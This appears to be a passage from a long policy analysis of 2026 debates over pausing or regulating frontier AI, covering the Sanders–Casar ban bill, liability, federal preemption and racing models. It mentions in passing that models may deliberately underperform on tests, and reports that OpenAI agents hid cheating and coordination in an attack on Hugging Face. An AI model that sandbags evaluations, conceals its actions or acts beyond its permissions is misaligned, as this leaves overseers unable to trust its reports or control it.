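| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Dangerous advances in capability | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | Countries that join |
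| AI Futures Project's "Plan A" | Frontier research | A couple of years | The United States and China |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for now all "advanced" development | Permanently for the first; until federal rules exist for the second | A new federal department |

### Why critics think pacing is too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods in Amodei's five principles are too short. "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating," Yoon told TechCrunch (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Gould and Bostock's estimate of a four-month delay supports his criticism of the waiting periods. But his claim about the plan as a whole is too strong, because Amodei would also let regulators block a training run, and the effect of that power would depend on how often they used it.

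The value of extra time also depends on how long the problem takes to solve. Pacing might be enough if researchers need 18 months to learn how to control superintelligence, but a delay of one or two years changes little if they need 20 years. Amodei's safeguard thresholds deal with this in principle, because they set no time limit.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could apply such thresholds. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, they argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They write that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

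*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which the case for a model's safety often rests:

1. If a model does not show a dangerous capability in tests, it probably cannot use that capability to do harm.
2. Evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives.

A model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms would undermine the first premise. The second fails if abilities appear without warning, as Pachocki thinks they may. These are good reasons to distrust a pass, but tests are still useful because a regulator has solid grounds to stop a model that does show a dangerous capability.

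A ban on large training runs would avoid much of this difficulty. Inspectors would need to establish that a company was training a large model, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity, but they wouldn't have to predict what the model could do.

Some people who accept the need for a stop would still rather wait. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists their reasons. One is that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable AI to work with, which resembles Amodei's view that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. Another is that the public may tolerate only a few months of stopping, which a pause now would waste. The essay's reply is that nobody can "pause on a dime" when stopping becomes important. Congress's record supports this reply, since it has passed no frontier AI law of any kind in the more than three and a half years since the open letter.

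### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced AI development".

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between their first one-page summary and the bill's introduction. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could have argued that models on sale today already met that definition. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando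 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This may be the strictest clause in the bill, because existing models may already fall under it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the July attack on Hugging Face. Taken literally, a ban on systems that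 can deceive people would cover those agents whether or not they counted as superintelligent.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this, with advice from a board of experts. The pause would last until the department was running and had written its rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

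The penalties are far heavier than California's. A person who broke or evaded the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early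 January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar is still promoting it, and wrote on the evening Amodei published his second essay that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### Employees who want training to stop

Some of the people building frontier models also want a stop. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, signed statements supporting the bill. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome on the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

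Others have spoken anonymously. After the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, some AI workers urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six people cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In November, Axios reported that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause the training of more powerful ones, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources, but nobody has published a count of the employees who want to stop.

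These employees have seen unreleased models, and those who hold shares could lose money if training stopped, so their warnings deserve some weight. But no one, inside the companies or outside, has experience controlling a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Even an estimate that high doesn't by itself favour a ban over pacing, because the choice depends on which policy would lower the risk more.

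### Replies about feasibility

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is mainly an objection about feasibility, because it is much weaker against a stop that those states also observe. Whether they would observe one depends on what governments could verify. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but their domestic pause would not wait for either. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to pausing first.

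A halt may be easier to enforce than it sounds. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* points out that nobody can stop people writing code, but governments could restrict training through the supply of advanced chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, and the most advanced production depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Restricting supply would give governments much more control over new chips than over those already installed in data centres.

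Defining what the law forbids is a harder problem. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that no technical, scientific or legal test can establish when a model has become superintelligent. He takes the term to mean surpassing the smartest humans alive, whereas the Sanders–Casar release refers only to "human cognitive performance". The limit would be very different if the benchmark were an average adult rather than a leading mathematician. Someone must also decide what counts as a domain and how many domains make up "most".

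Lawmakers have tried other definitions. A bill by the British MP Alex Sobel defines superintelligence as AI capable of seriously damaging the United Kingdom's security, according to Mondaq, which considered the bill unlikely to get far without government support. This definition avoids comparisons with human intelligence, but it could also cover a narrow hacking tool. S. 2938, a 2025 American testing bill summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses the same computing threshold as the three state laws, so a developer doesn't have to guess what the finished model will be able to do.

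To enforce a ban on superintelligence, the new department would have to measure capabilities with the same unreliable tests that Westover and Sheffield criticise. This weakens the claim that a prohibition is easier to enforce than graded thresholds. A halt to all training above a fixed amount of computing power would be much clearer, but it would stop many models that aren't superintelligent, and better algorithms could eventually produce a dangerous model below the limit.

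### Replies about desirability

Amodei's other two reasons would apply even if every country agreed to stop. He expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, wants him to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Amodei has come close to answering in public but has not done so. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, but slowing down is not the same as stopping. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further in January, saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing.

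Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. So he and the supporters of a ban agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable system. They disagree about what should happen while it is unknown whether AI can be built safely, and about who should decide. He would continue, with checks, until the evidence turned against him, whereas the 2025 Statement would make developers wait until the evidence was in their favour. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Anthropic does want governments to be able to stop development, and in June it called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

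The more concrete objection is that a stop would delay AI's benefits. Amodei began as a biologist and went into AI to speed up medical research. If a treatment needs a more capable model than today's, a pause delays it and harms the patients waiting for it. Supporters of a stop reply that people would keep the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues' agreement preserves access to current safe applications, and Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems. Semafor's columnist thinks today's capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now, as long as companies build more data centres. Sanders also wants to block that construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres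 until Congress passes safety legislation.

A temporary pause delays the benefits of more capable systems, while a permanent ban gives up any benefits that only a superintelligence could provide. Scher and colleagues and the signatories of the 2025 Statement leave open the option of building one later. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, even a developer that had solved the control problem would need Congress to repeal the ban before building one.

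## The case against slowing, and for light rules

Many opponents of slowing accept that powerful AI could be dangerous. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now a co-chair of his science and technology council, said in May 2025 that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry. But he thought people were hyping it "up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. Trump refuses to slow AI and says the industry already has enough regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

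The case for light rules has five arguments besides the fear of losing to China. They rest on different premises, and each is a stronger objection to some guardrails than to others.

| Argument | Rules it counts against most | Rules it largely leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers don't know enough yet | Permanent bans, thresholds fixed in statute | Incident reports, rules that expire |
| Courts and customers already reward safety | Licensing, approval before release | Incident reports, published test results |
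| Society can defend itself where people use AI | Limits on training and on open-weight models | Audits, reporting, duties on users |
| Rules concentrate power | Costly duties on small firms, powers to halt training | Cheap duties on the largest developers |
| The country needs a single rulebook | State laws | Federal laws, however strict |

### Acting before the harms are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody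 could have predicted its much larger effects with enough confidence to legislate.

Opponents of early rules emphasise how hard it is to predict a new technology's effects. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow experiments by default and deal with harms as they appear. The drafting of the EU's AI Act illustrates the difficulty of prediction. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the draft was still before the legislature, and lawmakers had to add new provisions.

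Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A perplexity limit passed in 2023 would probably have become outdated, because it would have missed the later gains from step-by-step reasoning.

But waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If Congress spends four years studying a harm, the models that prompted the study will be long out of date.

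Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could reverse easily and whose mistakes would show up early, rather than to wait. For AI, that favours rules that expire unless Congress renews them, definitions that an agency can update, and incident reports, which help a government find out what the harms are. A permanent ban on superintelligence fares worst by this standard. A licensing agency falls somewhere in between because it can revise its criteria but is hard to abolish once it has staff, a budget and companies that have paid to comply.

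The argument for waiting also assumes that early harms will be small enough to learn from. That was true of the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. But an engineered disease might cause an epidemic before there was clear evidence of the danger.

### Lawsuits and lost customers

When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He argued that companies that fear their own models already have every reason to slow down by themselves. They face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, he wrote, and the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. In the post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he called it "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability after the Hugging Face attack. A headline in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes his position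 as "You Don’t Need Washington’s Permission to Slow Down". Sacks added that if the companies demand their preferred regulations first, it will look like blackmail.

The way companies talk about their products gives this some support. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says people need agents they can trust to do what they ask, and thinks alignment could determine how fast Meta scales up its models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Even Amodei, who wants a law, compares his "race to the top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

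The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when liability gives companies enough incentive to prevent harm. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, as frontier AI companies do. It works badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

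A company that can't pay for all the damage a disaster would cause has less reason to prevent it than society does. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from *p* to *q*, the disaster would cause damage *H*, and the company has assets *A*. The precaution is worth up to (*p* − *q*) × *H* a year to society. But if *H* is larger than *A*, a company that considers only its own losses will spend no more than (*p* − *q*) × *A*. For example, if a precaution cuts the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, society should be willing to pay up to $50 billion a year for it, but such a company with $1 trillion in assets would pay at most $5 billion.

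A large company can pay in full for ordinary harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, so the liability argument is strong for most AI products. It is weak for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of slowing deployment, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

Victims may also struggle to win in court. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December, which will make it easier for some of them. Under strict liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU directive covers software, which suits Sacks's argument. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

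#### Does existing law already cover it?

Laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection still apply when the offender uses AI, as four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed in a joint statement in April 2023. Jennifer Huddleston and other analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want lawmakers to look for gaps in existing law before they write new statutes. Their argument is a good objection to a special law against AI fraud, because fraud is already illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

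Existing law covers loss of control much less well. The main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and neither published report on the July attack suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare stretching old laws to cover new technologies to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which save time at first but make later work harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

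David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that private incentives can pace frontier AI development. "Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?" (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei is very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf adds that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

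Customers and courts can punish only the failures they hear about. Until OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents, no customer could have held it against the company. Anyone who trusts the market to discipline developers therefore has good reason to support incident reports and published test results. The case for relying on the market counts mainly against approval before release, where an official's judgment replaces the company's.

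### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a different reason not to restrict models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) argues that AI will probably change society over decades and that people can remain in control of it. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

One argument for light rules is a forecast that AI will spread slowly. The forecast depends on separating progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to rearrange work, train staff and satisfy safety rules. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. If AI spreads at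 anything like that speed, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

Slow adoption also gives many people a chance to control the technology. A hospital or power company can decide which systems an AI agent may access, which actions need a person's approval and how to shut the agent down. These controls don't require the agent's goals to be perfectly aligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against deliberate misuse are also outside the model. In their example, an attacker who wants to trick a company's employee with a fraudulent email might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a friendly message. Each request looks innocent, and the model has no information about how the attacker plans to use the results. An email filter or a browser warning has a better chance of stopping the attack.

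They therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, to what they call nonproliferation, limiting who can have powerful models. They doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation as training gets cheaper. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few developers, so a failure at one could do more damage. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, supports a similar policy of punishing people who use AI harmfully but not regulating its development.

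This theory allows for rapid progress in the laboratory, so the fast gains in capabilities since 2025 do not refute it. But AI companies also use AI, and they have adopted it very quickly. They can let a model write most of their code without rebuilding a factory or waiting for a hospital's ethics committee, so adoption faces the fewest obstacles in the companies where recursive self-improvement would happen.

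The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. It happened before any customer could decide how to use the model safely, which weakens the case for regulating only customers' use. Yet ordinary security of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as tight limits on the agents' permissions, might well have prevented it.

Resilience also works better against some threats than others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, so defenders against an engineered disease would need to prepare long before they knew what it was.

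Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified how much regulation they accept. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own research. Both groups agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, that a secret "intelligence explosion" would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Such an explosion would start inside a company, so governments could hardly watch for it without some view of internal deployment. The resilience argument therefore counts against caps on training, bans on open-weight models and probably the waiting period, but gives some support to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

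### Fixed costs for small companies

Replying to Amodei's second essay, Sacks called the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit costs $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01 percent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10 percent. Large companies could then support safety rules partly because the rules keep smaller rivals out.

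Whether this happens depends mostly on whom a law covers. Sacks objects to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also fears that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model above the threshold "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The word "presumably" suggests that he was inferring this rather than quoting the bill.

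Lawmakers can fix both problems without giving up on regulation. The three state laws set a higher computing threshold than the draft bill, and their revenue test spares start-ups most of the duties even as computing power gets cheaper. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations as its sign of systemic risk, but under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than most fine-tuning needs.

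Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic rejects the charge of regulatory capture and points to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported.

Exempting smaller models also carries risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. A high threshold protects competition but exempts such models. That may be acceptable in a law meant to slow the frontier, but it would be a mistake to treat every model below the threshold as safe.

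Sacks also objects to the delays a regulator could cause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. In August Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted similar queues for testing models. He noted that regulators can take years to approve new drugs and aircraft.

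Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation and that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture. A law can also limit the wait by setting a deadline, as the pending bill for a compulsory federal review does. Sacks's complaint is much stronger against open-ended approval than against a review with a fixed deadline, and it doesn't apply to audits or incident reports that cause no delay.

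### Who should be able to stop a model

Some opponents worry more about the power a regulator would have over large companies than about small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator would be the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official who could block any training run might delay a company for criticising the president, or spare one whose owners had donated to him.

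Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also objects to concentrated power in private hands. In a July article for The Wall Street Journal, he opposed keeping superintelligence in the hands of a few organisations, Semafor reported. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the wider dispute as being about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Altman and Brockman value competition between companies and countries as a counterweight to concentrated power but still want shared limits on superintelligence, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

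Spreading powerful models makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse them. The benefit depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Wide access may make everyone safer if a model helps a million people find and fix software flaws, but if it helps one of them make a pathogen, the others may not be able to undo the damage.

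The fear of a powerful regulator is reasonable, but the government can already exert this kind of power without a frontier AI law. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the Commerce Department invoked export controls in June to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

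*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that some AI executives who backed Trump's deregulation described his ad hoc crackdown as worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The administration has not abandoned this approach. In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

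A statute giving officials the power to stop a model could require them to publish their criteria, give written reasons and meet deadlines, and it could let companies appeal to a court. It would also make that power permanent and pass it on to every later administration, including ones its drafters distrust. People worried about abuse care more about these procedural limits than about whether the law is nominally strict or light. Incident reports and audits worry them much less, as long as officials can't use the results to stop a model at will.

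### One rulebook for the country

The last argument is that states should not set the rules for AI models. Companies offer the same model in every state, so one large state's requirements can determine how those companies behave everywhere. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, supported a 2025 proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress set a national transparency standard for models and that states police harmful uses within their borders.

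The existing state rules for frontier models cause less trouble than the word "patchwork" suggests. When rules differ only in strictness, a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports also meets California's longer one. The problem would be much worse if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, or if several states each demanded their own test before release. Dozens of slightly different definitions would also cost companies money, even without a direct conflict. California's SB 53 addresses part of the problem by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own.

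The case for one rulebook is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody yet knows which rules work. If that claim is true, there is some reason to let Illinois try outside audits while California does without them, and compare the results. A mistaken national rule would apply everywhere, leaving no state with a different rule for comparison. Opponents of state laws can answer that the experiments aren't separate when every developer follows the strictest state's rules, but then they need to show that those rules go too far.

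A single federal rulebook would not necessarily be light. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, that would be deregulation, but a national licensing system would be stricter than anything a state has now. Advocates of light rules may also have less say over what a federal law contains than they expected when they began asking for one, because, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

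## Does competition defeat voluntary restraint? The theory

Sacks thinks companies that fear their own models can slow down whenever they like. Amodei thinks a company that slows down alone falls behind one that doesn't. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show the conditions under which either would be right. It can't show which of those conditions hold in the AI industry, because most of the game-theory models below use assumed numbers.

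### Careful or fast

Suppose two developers must each choose to be careful or fast. In the table, higher numbers are better for the developer in the first column, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 4 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 3 |
| Fast | Fast | 2 | 2 |
| Careful | Fast | 1 | 1 |

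The games differ only in whether a developer would rather cheat on a careful rival or join it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival goes fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each by being careful. Promises don't help, even when each developer is certain the other will keep its word, because going fast against a careful rival still gives the highest payoff. For both to be careful, something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for going fast.

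In the assurance game, a developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful too, and goes fast only because it fears that the rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which calls this a trust dilemma, points out that it has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast. In each, neither could do better by changing its own choice alone. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 2 + *p* from going fast, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. Credible information that the rival is likely to be careful can therefore be enough to make a developer careful. A law might be a good way to provide that information, but it wouldn't have to punish anyone.

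The game that AI developers face depends largely on how dangerous they think haste is. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, if either developer goes fast, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 4 × (1 − *d*) on average, which falls below the 3 each gets when both are careful if *d* is more than 25 percent. At 30 percent, going fast against a careful rival is worth 2.8, going fast together is worth 1.4 and being careful alone is worth 0.7, which makes it an assurance game. But however high the risk, a developer in this example never gains by being careful alone, because the rival's haste endangers both anyway.

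Developers may also disagree about the risk. If a worried developer puts it at 40 percent and a relaxed one at 5 percent, the relaxed one will go fast whatever it learns about the other. Accurate information then only confirms the worried developer's fear that its rival will go fast. Information can replace enforcement only if every developer that matters is worried enough.

The usual argument for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out that view as a payoff table in order to dispute it, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that, for states, superintelligence is dangerous enough to make the race a trust dilemma instead. Companies' own statements don't settle which dilemma developers face. Altman and Brockman complain that they can't tell whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. A developer in a trust dilemma would say this, but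 one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to, since it benefits when its rivals hold back.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice with the following rules:

1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
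3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference to the disaster risk.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

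Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, and *e* is 0.4. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, for a payoff of about the same amount. If the rival stays behind, it gets 0.6*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 0.6 to the rival. Overtaking gives the rival more if *s* is above 0.5. The leader can't choose a higher level than that without losing the race, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

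In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. A smaller lead means less safety. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. That is worrying if the leading American companies are as close together as Amodei says.

#### Adding a legal minimum

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a legal minimum, but one is easy to add. If both teams must keep safety at 0.8 or above, the chance of disaster can't exceed 20 percent, and it actually falls much further because the rival can't go below 0.8. The leader, with its lead of 0.2, therefore wins at any safety level below 1 and can be almost completely safe.

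| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Leader alone commits to 0.8 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | About 40% | About 0.36 | About 0.6 |
| Minimum of 0.8 for both | Leader | Just under 1 | Near 0 | Almost 1 | About 0.6 |

Both teams are better off under the common rule than with no rule, but the leader won't adopt the same standard alone, because it would lose the race and the public would still face a 40 percent chance of disaster. This is the strongest form of Amodei's argument for a law.

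The common rule works by restraining the team in second place. A minimum of 0.3 would achieve nothing, since the rival would not have gone lower anyway. If a law exempted a close follower, perhaps because its revenue was too small, the leader could be in much the same position as if it had committed to 0.8 alone. The example assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which is doubtful given the weaknesses of today's tests.

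#### More teams and more information

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. A cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes a win riskier by ε, and the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so each additional team makes all of them less careful.

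The next table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every case where there is any. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capability, because a team that doesn't know it is nearly level with a rival can't tell that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability (private information), mainly the weak teams take risks, and they seldom win. There are exceptions at other values of µ and *e*. Full information can be safer than private information when µ and *e*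 are both low, and extra teams can reduce the risk under private information if capability matters a great deal.

The danger from information about rivals depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which a small lead raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are highly decisive.

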